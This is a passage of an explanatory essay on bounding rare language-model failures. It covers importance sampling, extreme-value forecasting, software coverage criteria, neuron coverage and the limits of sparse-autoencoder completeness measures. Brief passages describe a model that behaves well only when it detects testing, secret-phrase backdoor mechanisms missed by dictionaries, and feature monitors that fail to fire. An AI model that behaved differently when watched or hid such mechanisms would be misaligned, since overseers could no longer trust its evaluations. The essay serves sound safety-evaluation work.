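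To avoid sampling so much, they used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its residual stream a direction that separates harmful from harmless examples. They sampled answers $x_i$ from this version and corrected for the change:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the altered model, and $h$ is 1 if a language model used as a judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method gave estimates that matched those from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

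Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower rates. They adjusted the original model's weights until the rare event became common, and they did not need examples of the event to start. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, and compared the results with independent estimates. In the settings they could check best, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, counting the computation used for the adjustment. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

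The method can also miss cases, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. If the altered model seldom fails in one of the ways the original can, most samples will not contain that failure, and the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered model. They sample only from the original, and use its internal activity to judge which half-finished answers are heading towards the event and should get more of the samples.

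All of these methods hold the prompt fixed and vary the answer. Earlier, in 2024, Wu and Hilton fixed the rule for answering and varied the prompt, posing the problem of estimating how often a random input makes the model rank a particular token first. Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that methods searching for such inputs often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero, although it is above zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each recorded activity vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that $n$ inputs yield $n^2$ cases. It tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not.

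Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages, so that nine stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a combined probability of 1 in a billion. It samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activity, so any error in the fit affects the estimate. On transformers of one, two and four layers, it generally did as well as or better than the recombining method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so someone auditing for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

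Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to draw out a behaviour. For each prompt in the small set, they find the probability $p$ that it draws out the behaviour and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest score expected among $n$ prompts rises linearly with $\ln n$, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000 for models asked about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all their settings for this task, the share was 72%, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability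 of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same advice.

### The assumptions that machine time cannot buy

With methods like these, knowing the profile and recognising a failure are often bigger obstacles than machine time to bounding the rate of a failure that researchers can define.

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this by testing on past queries, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users move into new settings as models improve and that attackers adapt. Small differences in wording can also greatly change the chance of a failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, one of the five models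 tested, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

Repeated answers to a single prompt are independent, since the model samples each one separately, but answers to many prompts don't form one large independent sample. Suppose a model gives 3,000 answers without a failure, 100 to each of 30 prompts. As evidence about new prompts, these count as only 30 trials, so by the rule of three up to 10% of prompts could still make the model fail every time. Failures in use also cluster, because people share prompts that cause them.

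Recognising a failure is easy when a program crashes, but much harder when the failure is plausible bad advice. Butler and Finelli noted that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it. Language models now do much of the judging, and Angell and colleagues list their judge's mistakes as a source of error. If a judge catches only a share $s$ of real failures, the chance of a clean run becomes $(1-sp)^n$ and the bound rises to $3/(sn)$, so a judge that catches half of the failures doubles the bound. If a judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, the test puts no bound on the rate of that kind, however many answers the judge reads. False alarms add work, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 will produce about 100 flags in a million answers, and someone has to check them. Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen is a separate problem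 with its own methods.

The assumption that the system stays the same is weak for a product that developers keep retraining. Further training can change weights throughout the network, so failure-free tests of the old model are evidence about the new one only to the extent that someone can argue the two behave alike. Even if the weights stay fixed, a model that could tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested, and the measured failure rate would then apply only to tests.

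## What does complete coverage of a program's code show?

Bounding a failure rate requires tests drawn at random from real use, often in very large numbers. Programmers more often write a few hundred or a few thousand tests by hand. To judge whether these are enough, many use a coverage criterion, a rule specifying which parts of a system the tests must exercise. A set of tests, or test suite, has complete coverage under a criterion once it has exercised all of those parts. AI researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage.

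### The main criteria

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation engineers, uses an example to show that even full statement coverage is a weak standard. The example program divides $z$ by $x$ if $x$ is greater than 1 and $y$ is 0, and then adds 1 to $z$ if $z$ is 2 or $y$ is greater than 1. A single test with $x=2$, $y=0$ and $z=4$ runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first check, the test would still have passed.

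Branch coverage requires tests to make every choice in the program go each way at least once. Aviation engineers call it decision coverage and also count true-or-false expressions that do not control a choice. A path is one complete route through the code. Sprenkle (2025), in slides for a university course, defines path coverage as the share of paths that the tests take.

One decision can depend on several conditions. For example, a program might treat an aircraft as landed if the left wheels bear weight (A) or the right wheels do (B). For each criterion below, the table gives a test suite that satisfies it and a programming mistake the suite would miss. "TF" is a test in which A is true and B is false.

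| Criterion | What the tests must show | Tests | A mistake they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | The decision comes out both true and false | TF, FF | The program checks only A |
| Condition coverage | Each condition takes both values | TF, FT | The program always answers "landed" |
| Condition/decision coverage | The decision and each condition take both values | TT, FF | The program requires A and B |
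| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Each condition can change the decision by itself | TF, FT, FF | The program requires exactly one of A and B |
| Multiple condition coverage | Every combination of conditions occurs | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

MC/DC works by comparing pairs of tests. TF and FF differ only in A, and the correct answer changes from "landed" to "not landed", so the pair shows that A matters. FT and FF show the same for B. MC/DC generally needs at least $n+1$ tests for a decision with $n$ conditions, while trying every combination takes $2^n$. Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne systems. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second, but MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

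Aviation rules therefore required MC/DC for the most critical software, level A, whose failure could prevent an aircraft from flying or landing safely. DO-178B, the standard in force in 2001, required decision coverage for level B software and statement coverage for level C. The current version, DO-178C, still requires MC/DC at level A, according to LDRA, which sells testing tools. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its own safety-critical software.

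Criterion X subsumes criterion Y if every suite that satisfies X also satisfies Y. MC/DC subsumes decision coverage by definition. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage if the program has no unreachable code, because a suite that takes every branch also runs every statement along those branches. Condition coverage doesn't subsume decision coverage, because TF and FT give each condition both values but never produce the answer "not landed". Path coverage and MC/DC don't subsume each other. A single choice that depends on "A or B" has only two paths, and a suite can take both without showing that B matters. MC/DC doesn't require tests to combine the outcomes of separate choices.

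The tests a criterion requires can also depend on how the programmer wrote the code. Hayhurst and colleagues compare a one-line program, "(P or Q) and R", with a version that computes "P or Q" on one line and combines the result with R on the next. Both always give the same answer. A set of three tests achieves MC/DC for each line of the longer version but not for the one-line version. In those tests, Q alone makes "P or Q" true only when R is false, so Q never affects the final answer. If the programmer had forgotten Q, the program would still give the right final answer in all three tests.

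### Full coverage from a single test

For example, a function might return a total divided by a count. A tester tries a total of 10 and a count of 4, and gets 2.5. The function has one statement, one path and no decisions, so this test achieves full coverage under every criterion above. The function still fails when the count is zero.

A tester who happened to try a count of zero would also have achieved full coverage, and would have found the fault. Coverage records that the division ran but not which numbers it ran on. So even when one criterion subsumes another, a suite that satisfies only the weaker one can find a fault that a suite satisfying the stronger one misses, if the weaker suite happens to include the right value.

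Suppose the programmer fixes the function by adding "if the count is zero, return 0". The original test now takes only one of the two branches, so branch coverage falls from 100% to 50% although the program has improved.

Tests that cover every branch can also miss failures that depend on a combination of branches. Dijkstra's program with 20 successive choices has $2^{20}$ paths, or 1,048,576. If the choices are independent, two tests can cover all of its branches, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. Suppose a divisor starts at 1, the third choice sets it to 0 if its condition is true, the seventeenth sets it back to 1 if its condition is true, and the last line divides by it. Both tests pass, but the program divides by zero whenever the third condition is true and the seventeenth is false, which happens on 262,144 paths, a quarter of the total.

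Testers could find this fault by running all million paths, which is feasible for a fast program. But 60 choices would give more than $10^{18}$ paths, and a loop with no fixed limit gives infinitely many. Even full path coverage would miss the fault in the division function.

### Code that nobody wrote

The division function failed because a check was missing, which testers call a fault of omission. Coverage cannot reveal such faults directly, because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run. *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) describes a program that calls a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for success and for the fatal error reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it would look redundant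 because it would not increase coverage.

Testers can look for missing code by comparing the program with an outside reference, such as a list of requirements. Aviation engineers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. If the program is required to recover from recoverable errors, someone has to write a test for that, however much of the code other tests already run. The comparison does not reveal missing code if the requirement for it is also missing. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in code from omissions in design and in requirements.

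The same limit applies to looking for dangers in a neural network. A list of the network's features might reveal a harmful mechanism, but it could not directly show that training never produced a particular safeguard, such as a check that would stop the model from giving out someone's home address.

Aviation engineers also use coverage to support the claim that software has no unintended functions. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the reasoning from official guidance on DO-178B. Tests written from the requirements show that the program does what it should. If those tests also exercise all of the code thoroughly, no code is left over that could be doing something else. The guidance describes this only as giving "a greater level of confidence", and that caution is justified because an unintended function may have no code of its own. For example, a web server that returns whichever file a visitor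 names can run exactly the same lines for a public page and for its password file.

Tests can also cover every statement in a program's source code without covering all of its machine code. A compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for the machine, can turn one statement into several instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the software engineer Boris Beizer that tests covering every statement of good modern code with a lot of logic might cover 75% or less of the resulting machine code.

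### When passing tests would be enough

Five years after Dijkstra's remark, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly chosen tests can show the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the criterion for choosing tests to be reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if the test suites that satisfy it either all pass or all expose an error. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion exposes it.

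To prove this, suppose a suite satisfies such a criterion and passes, but the program has an error. Since the criterion is valid, some suite that satisfies it exposes an error. Since it is also reliable, every suite that satisfies it must then expose an error, including the one that passed, which is a contradiction.

For the division function, the criterion "run every statement" is valid because a suite that includes a count of zero satisfies it and fails, but it is not reliable because a suite that uses only a count of 4 also satisfies it and passes. The criterion "use only a count of 1" is reliable but not valid, because every suite that satisfies it passes. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples showing that running all of a program's statements, conditions or paths does not make a test reliable. They acknowledged that their theorem is useful in practice only if someone can show that a test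 is reliable, and reliability depends on the errors the tester is trying to find.

Coverage criteria are a form of partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and test some from each. Branch coverage, for example, groups inputs by the branches they take. In *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) concluded from theoretical models that partition testing, as usually practised, does little to increase confidence in a program that passes, although testing every group seems better than choosing inputs at random. They found it more valuable when failures are fairly likely and testers draw the groups narrowly around the failures they expect.

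A thousand random tests have a 63% chance of finding a failure in a program that fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. Dividing the inputs into two equal groups and running 500 tests in each gives the same 63% chance if all the failures are in one group, because 1 in 500 of that group's inputs fail. If the group with all the failures instead has 90% of the inputs, running 500 tests in each group gives only a 43% chance. But if the tester can isolate a group in which every input fails, such as the inputs with a count of zero, one test from that group is enough.

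Dividing the inputs into groups also takes time. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* considers an ideal technique that picks one input from each group, and examines how long the analysis for each pick can take before random testing becomes more efficient. Tests picked to run particular lines also give no bound through the rule of three, even if they all pass.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

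In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether coverage helps in practice to predict which test suites find faults. They used five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew tests at random from each program's suite to make 31,000 smaller suites, 1,000 of each size, starting from 3 tests. They needed many known faults, so they used mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, and records how many of the altered copies a suite catches.

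They measured the relationship with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by faults caught, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and $-1$ if they are opposite. When they ignored the size of the suites, $\tau$ for statement coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95. They also compared suites of the same size, because larger suites both cover more code and catch more faults. This always lowered the correlation, generally to a moderate level. For a date and time library, $\tau$ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for a program that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

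A suite with more coverage can catch more faults simply by reaching more of them. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also measured how thoroughly each suite tested the code it ran, by counting only the faults in that code. For suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and this measure was generally low. Stricter coverage criteria gave almost the same rankings as statement coverage. The researchers concluded that developers should not use coverage as a target, and that the aviation requirement for MC/DC "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

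This evidence does not settle the case for MC/DC, since the researchers measured a related but even more demanding criterion and used ordinary open-source programs. The study also provides little evidence about complete coverage. The programs' full suites ran between 27% and 91% of the statements, and few of the smaller suites reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found benefits. The researchers also left out up to 35% of the altered copies because they assumed that any copy the full suite missed behaved exactly like the original.

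At the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), by Gopinath and colleagues, reached a conclusion more favourable to coverage. Developers usually have one suite to judge, not thousands for the same program, so the study compared suites across some 250 Java projects. Statement coverage predicted the share of altered programs a suite caught better than branch or path coverage did, and adding the number of tests to the model did not improve the prediction.

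Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of this dispute, later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020), which argued that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading. Developers write tests for new features or known bugs, and the size of the suite follows from that. Coverage and size are also so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, even if coverage is what makes the suites better.

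Chen and colleagues also pointed out a mathematical limit on some of these correlations. If the outcome is simply whether a suite finds one particular fault, and a share $p$ of suites find it, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with a normally distributed score can be at most

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\; e^{-z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The limit is about 0.8 when half of the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 90% do. For one fault, 91% of suites containing a tenth of the available tests found it, so even a perfect predictor would have seemed only moderately good. This objection applies most directly to studies of individual real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of artificial faults that each suite caught, and used Kendall's $\tau$, so for their study the objections about size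 matter more.

Chen and colleagues compared test suites on 231 real bugs from five Java programs. They built suites by going through the developers' tests in random order and keeping each one that covered new code. On average, these suites were more likely to find the bug than random suites of the same size. They also did at least as well as suites built in the same way to catch altered copies of the program, until no remaining test covered new code. After that, the best results came from adding tests that caught further altered copies.

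Another of their experiments bears more directly on complete coverage. The researchers took test suites that found a bug and cut them down to just enough tests to preserve the coverage. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to find the bug, so suites with equal coverage of the same code can differ a great deal in what they find. The real bugs were ones that developers had already found and fixed, so the experiment cannot show how coverage relates to bugs that nobody has noticed.

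### Finding what nobody tested

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test ran a line, the tests provide no direct evidence about what that line does. *Test Coverage*, on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends running a coverage tool occasionally to look at the untested code and decide whether it is worrying. It quotes Marick's warning that if coverage can detect weaknesses in a test suite, the suite probably has others that coverage can't detect.

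A well-known security bug shows how useful measuring coverage can be. In 2014, Apple disclosed that a duplicated line, "goto fail", in its code for secure internet connections made the program skip the check of a server's signature, so an attacker could impersonate a secure website. *Learning from Apple's #gotofail Security Bug* recommends measuring coverage once tests exist. A coverage report would have marked the signature check as code that no test had run, and a programmer trying to write a test for it would have discovered that the check was unreachable.

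When tests leave some code unexercised, aviation engineers look for the reason. The tests may be inadequate, a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. If more tests are needed, the guidance quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues says to write them from the requirements, because testers who work from the code tend to assume the program's output is correct.

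## Can coverage be measured in a neural network?

A coverage report shows a programmer which lines of code no test has run. Researchers would like a similar figure for neural networks, but the word "coverage" refers to two different quantities. Software engineers measure the share of a network's parts that a set of tests activates. Interpretability researchers want to know what share of the network's computation they have explained, because a claim that a danger is absent depends on how much remains unexplained. A high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. A few thousand prompts can activate every neuron in a model that nobody understands, and researchers can fully explain one small circuit without studying the rest of the model.

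### Counting the neurons that tests activate

In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage as part of DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks. They counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded a chosen threshold $t$ on at least one test:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons with output above } t \text{ on some test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

Coverage in a neural network is measured by analogy with code coverage. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron produces a number for every input, so testers have to choose a threshold above which it counts as active. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, gave Meta's language model Llama-2 sets of 5,000 inputs, which covered 97% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75.

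At the lowest threshold, 5,000 inputs covered 100% of the neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers had kept only inputs that the model classified correctly, so the tests reached full coverage without exposing any errors. Small changes to the spelling or wording of the same inputs then caused errors.

Later criteria use finer units, such as sections of each neuron's range, or larger ones, such as groups of neurons. Some of these criteria take too much computation to use on a language model. One requires the tests to produce every on-off combination for every group of neurons of a given size within a layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 1.3 billion such combinations for groups of three.

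In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues argued that coverage criteria for networks could be misleading, because tools that reported high coverage had found errors by searching for them, not because their coverage was high. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage made generated tests less effective at exposing defects. This work was mostly on networks that process images, so it left open whether coverage would work better for language models.

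### Seven criteria on language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers. They mention five models in their introduction, but their main results are for BERT, Llama-2 and T5, which represent the three main transformer designs. The models performed four classification tasks, and Llama-2 and T5 also performed two text-generation tasks.

The researchers wanted to know whether coverage rises because tests expose errors or only because the tests are new. For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In one task, the model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

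The table shows how much coverage rose in models of Llama-2's design when the researchers added each set of copies to the originals. A coverage of 1 is normally complete.

| Criterion | What it counts | Copies the model got right | Copies the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | Neurons whose output exceeds the threshold | +0.019 | +0.041 |
| K-multisection coverage (100 sections) | Sections reached within the range each neuron showed on training data | +0.038 | +0.042 |
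| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs above or below that range | +0.216 | +0.221 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above that range | +0.218 | +0.226 |
| NLC | How much the neurons in a layer vary, alone and together | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| NLC+ | The same, skipping inputs that would lower the score | +0.025 | +0.018 |
| Causality-aware coverage | Connections between neurons that the tests reveal as causal | +0.001 | +0.006 |

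Harmless misspellings accounted for nearly all of the rise in coverage. Across the three designs and all settings, the copies that fooled the model added only about a quarter of a percentage point more coverage than the copies that didn't. This difference is 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results section, while the published entries average about 0.23 points. It was statistically detectable for most of the criteria, but it is too small to help a tester judge whether a suite exposes errors.

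NLC's score can fall when testers add a test, which would be strange in a measure of code coverage. This happens because NLC measures variation, and new inputs close to the average reduce variation. NLC+ avoids the fall by skipping such inputs, but its score then depends on the order of the inputs.

The criteria were much better at measuring how varied a set of tests is. The researchers compared 5,000 different inputs with two suites made by repeatedly altering a small group of them, one the same size as the original and one larger. A criterion passed if it scored the different inputs highest, the larger suite of near-copies next and the smaller one lowest. This happened in 26 of 33 classification cases. With the writing tasks added, the published results come to 44 of 55 cases, although the paper's summary gives 44 of 56.

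A further check compared test suites of 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage ranked these suites as expected in 30 of 33 cases, so it could help someone choose a balanced set of examples when there is no time to label them all. Some of the failures in both checks occurred because coverage was already close to 100%, leaving little room for a better suite to score higher.

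Coverage also helped somewhat in the search for errors. The researchers randomly altered 1,000 inputs to make 10,000 new ones, and 15.89% of these fooled the model. They then repeated the search, but kept altering any input that had raised coverage. The share rose to only 16.04% when basic neuron coverage guided the search, but to 20.45% with three criteria together, a gain of 4.56 percentage points over random changes. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which does not match these results. The comparison used the same number of inputs for both searches but not the same computing time, and the guided search took about 265 seconds longer.

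Part of the weakness may come from how the researchers adapted the criteria. They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, so a neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long passage can look inactive. A more basic problem is that, if features overlap as superposition predicts, one neuron can respond to many of them. A test about cookery might activate a neuron that also contributes to advice on poisons, and the neuron would then count as covered even though no test had involved poisons.

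### Using features as the units

Sparse autoencoder features seem to offer better units, because each one is supposed to represent a single recognisable thing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, developed a measure called feature activation coverage to judge whether a dataset for training a model is varied enough. They first run a large reference dataset through the model and its autoencoder and record which entries become active. A language model then helps to pick out the entries that matter for the task. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of relevant entries active on the reference data and $F_{\text{new}}$ is the set active on the new data, then

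$$\text{feature activation coverage} = \frac{|F_{\text{new}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

If the reference data activate 1,000 relevant entries and the new data activate 900 of them, the coverage is 90%.

An uncovered feature, unlike an uncovered neuron, usually has a description, so someone can write an example that should activate it. Li and colleagues automated this by having a language model write candidate texts for each missing feature and keeping those that activated the feature strongly. A model trained on 2,000 of these texts followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. Feature activation coverage also had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training.

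These results concern the variety of training data. The study did not test whether a test suite with higher feature coverage finds more faults in a model. Activating a feature once also doesn't show that the model handles it properly, just as running a division with a count of 4 doesn't show what happens when the count is zero.

The measure is also limited by its denominator. $F_{\text{ref}}$ contains only features that the reference data activated and that the language model classified as relevant. A feature that becomes active only when a user mentions a particular password would probably be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so coverage could reach 100% without it. The same is true of anything the dictionary has no entry for.

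### No agreed total

Coverage is a percentage, so measuring it requires a total. A tool can count the branches in a program by reading its code, because a programmer wrote each one. People can also count the requirements in a written request. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to test programs written by language models. One example is a request for a function that averages a range of whole numbers, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if the range is backwards. This request has three requirements, and the researchers can check whether the tests address each one. Tests guided by this kind of coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults in two collections of programming problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage.

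Researchers can count a network's neurons and weights just as exactly, but not its features. They choose the number of entries in a dictionary before they train it. Only about 12 million of the 34 million entries in the largest Sonnet dictionary were ever active in a large sample of text. In a bigger dictionary, one entry often splits into several narrower ones, so the count rises even if nobody has explained anything new. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can also contain different entries.

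Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, point out that nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check whether an autoencoder has found them. A model may not even have a definite number of features, since it can combine several to refer to one thing.

Researchers have no total number of features to divide by, so they report percentages of other quantities. Barez and colleagues list reconstruction, recovered loss and unexplained variance as the measures of completeness for sparse autoencoders. Researchers also measure coverage against lists of known concepts and sets of prompts.

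### Variance explained

Variance explained is the share of the variation in a model's activity that a dictionary reproduces. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activity vector, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over a large sample of tokens. A dictionary that reproduced everything would score 100%, and one that always returned the average would score zero. The Sonnet dictionaries explained roughly two thirds or more.

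A good score does not show that the entries correspond to the model's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with artificial data generated from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average. They trained autoencoders that could use 5, 11 or 18 entries at a time. The one that could use 11 recovered the features exactly, while the one that could use 5 blended features that tended to occur together.

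They then built an autoencoder by hand with all 50 correct directions and also limited it to 5 active entries. Its average squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the autoencoder with the blended entries, so anyone choosing by variance explained would have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that whenever the limit on active entries is too low, training leads away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there.

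Blending also gives an entry a negative amount of things that rarely occur with its subject. They suggest, for example, that an entry for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, only because the two seldom share a page. They believe that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active entries. Their artificial features were all at right angles, which makes the problem easier than in a real model.

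A possible remedy is to choose the limit at which the entries overlap least. In the artificial setting, this method picked the correct limit, and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it picked the limit at which the entries were most useful for detecting known concepts. The method helps researchers choose between dictionaries, but it does not show how much of the model a dictionary has left out.

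### Loss recovered

Like the training rule, variance explained weighs activity by its size alone. Loss recovered depends instead on how the model uses the activity. Researchers replace the activity at one layer with the dictionary's approximation, let the model continue from there, and see how much worse it becomes at predicting text. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{dict}}$ its loss with the approximation in place and $L_0$ its loss when researchers set the activity to zero, then

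$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

Setting a layer's activity to zero usually ruins a language model's predictions, so $L_0$ is very high and even a mediocre dictionary scores well. For example, if $L$ is 2, $L_0$ is 12 and $L_{\text{dict}}$ is 2.5, the dictionary has recovered 95% of the loss, but the model typically gives the correct next token about 61% of the probability that the original model gave it.

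In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that a dictionary with 16 million entries recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4. But with the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

The measure is also an average over ordinary text. If a dictionary reproduced the activity perfectly except on one token in a million, where it raised the loss by 10, the average loss would rise by 0.00001. In the example above, that would lower the loss recovered by one part in a million. A dictionary could therefore omit a mechanism that acts only on those rare tokens and still get almost the same score.

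### Checklists and traced prompts

When people can write down a complete list of concepts, they can count how many a dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for chemical elements, cities, animals, foods and London boroughs, and found features for about 60% of the boroughs. Their most useful finding was that a dictionary had about an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were ever active. By that rule, the largest dictionary, with 12 million active features, would probably miss a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

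A checklist can overstate how complete a dictionary is, depending on what counts as finding a concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny model that represented 22 features and looked for each one in two dictionaries. A common test counts a feature as found if some entry has nearly the same direction. Two of the 22 features in the well-trained dictionary, and 17 in the poor one, passed this test even though the matching entry was never active when the feature was present.

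One cause was that the model had stored some features in exactly opposite directions. The test accepts a match in either direction, but an entry's activation is never negative, so an entry could match a feature and respond only to its opposite. Bal could still use some of these entries to change the model's output, but a monitor that watched them for the feature would not have detected it.

Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2. Only 7 had a match, and the matching entry for one of those was never active. Bal is an independent researcher working alone, the counts are small and the search covered one layer, so these figures are not estimates for larger models. Still, for any checklist, it matters whether an entry works as well as whether it exists.

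Dangers are harder to check in this way than boroughs, because the list would have to include dangers that nobody has thought of.

In 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method in which researchers replace a model's MLPs with a more readable network and trace which features led to a particular output. Anthropic's researchers reported that this gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a different kind of percentage because its total is a set of prompts, which people can count. But the researchers chose the prompts and judged whether the insight was satisfying. Even a successful trace explains only part of the computation behind one output, and it does not explain why the attention heads attended to the tokens they did.

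Barez and colleagues also point out that two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so the replacement may contain circuits that the original lacks, or lack circuits that the original contains. Researchers who find no deception circuit in the replacement therefore can't conclude that the original has none.

### Why 95% of the variance is not 95% of the dangers

If a dictionary explains 95% of the variance in a model's activity, it does not follow that any given danger has a 95% chance of being in the dictionary. That would be true if dangers were spread through the activity in proportion to its variance, but there is no reason to expect this.

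A feature that is active with strength $a$ on a small share $q$ of tokens, and is at right angles to the others, contributes about $q a^2$ to the variance. If 100 such features are active on a typical token, each with strength 1, the total variance is about 100. A harmful feature of the same strength that is active on 1 token in 100,000 contributes 0.00001, or a ten-millionth of the total.

The dictionary could leave this feature out and still explain 99.99999% of the variance. If it explains 95%, the unexplained 5% could contain 500,000 features like it. A feature that acts weakly but often can also be hard to notice, because a tenth of the strength contributes only a hundredth as much variance. Later layers might still amplify it until it determines the output.

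Training makes autoencoders more likely to omit rare features, because it prioritizes whatever reduces the total error most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that autoencoders recover a concept less reliably when it is absent from the activity they are trained on or extremely rare in it. Many dangers would be rare in this sense. If developers have trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the features involved in giving that help may seldom be active in the text researchers collect, and a mechanism that responds to one secret phrase may never be active in it.

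Researchers can improve their chances of finding a danger by training specialised dictionaries on text in which it is more likely to appear. According to the survey, a comparison between a specialised and a general dictionary should state what data each one used, since an apparent improvement in the method may only reflect better coverage. Someone also has to choose the texts. A dictionary trained on chemistry papers might recover many more features about toxic compounds, but it would not make a danger outside chemistry any easier to find.

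## What does a negative screening test show, and how is its miss rate learned?

Coverage measures how much of a system people have examined, not how often they would overlook a danger in the parts they examined. Doctors have studied this miss rate closely because most screening results are negative.

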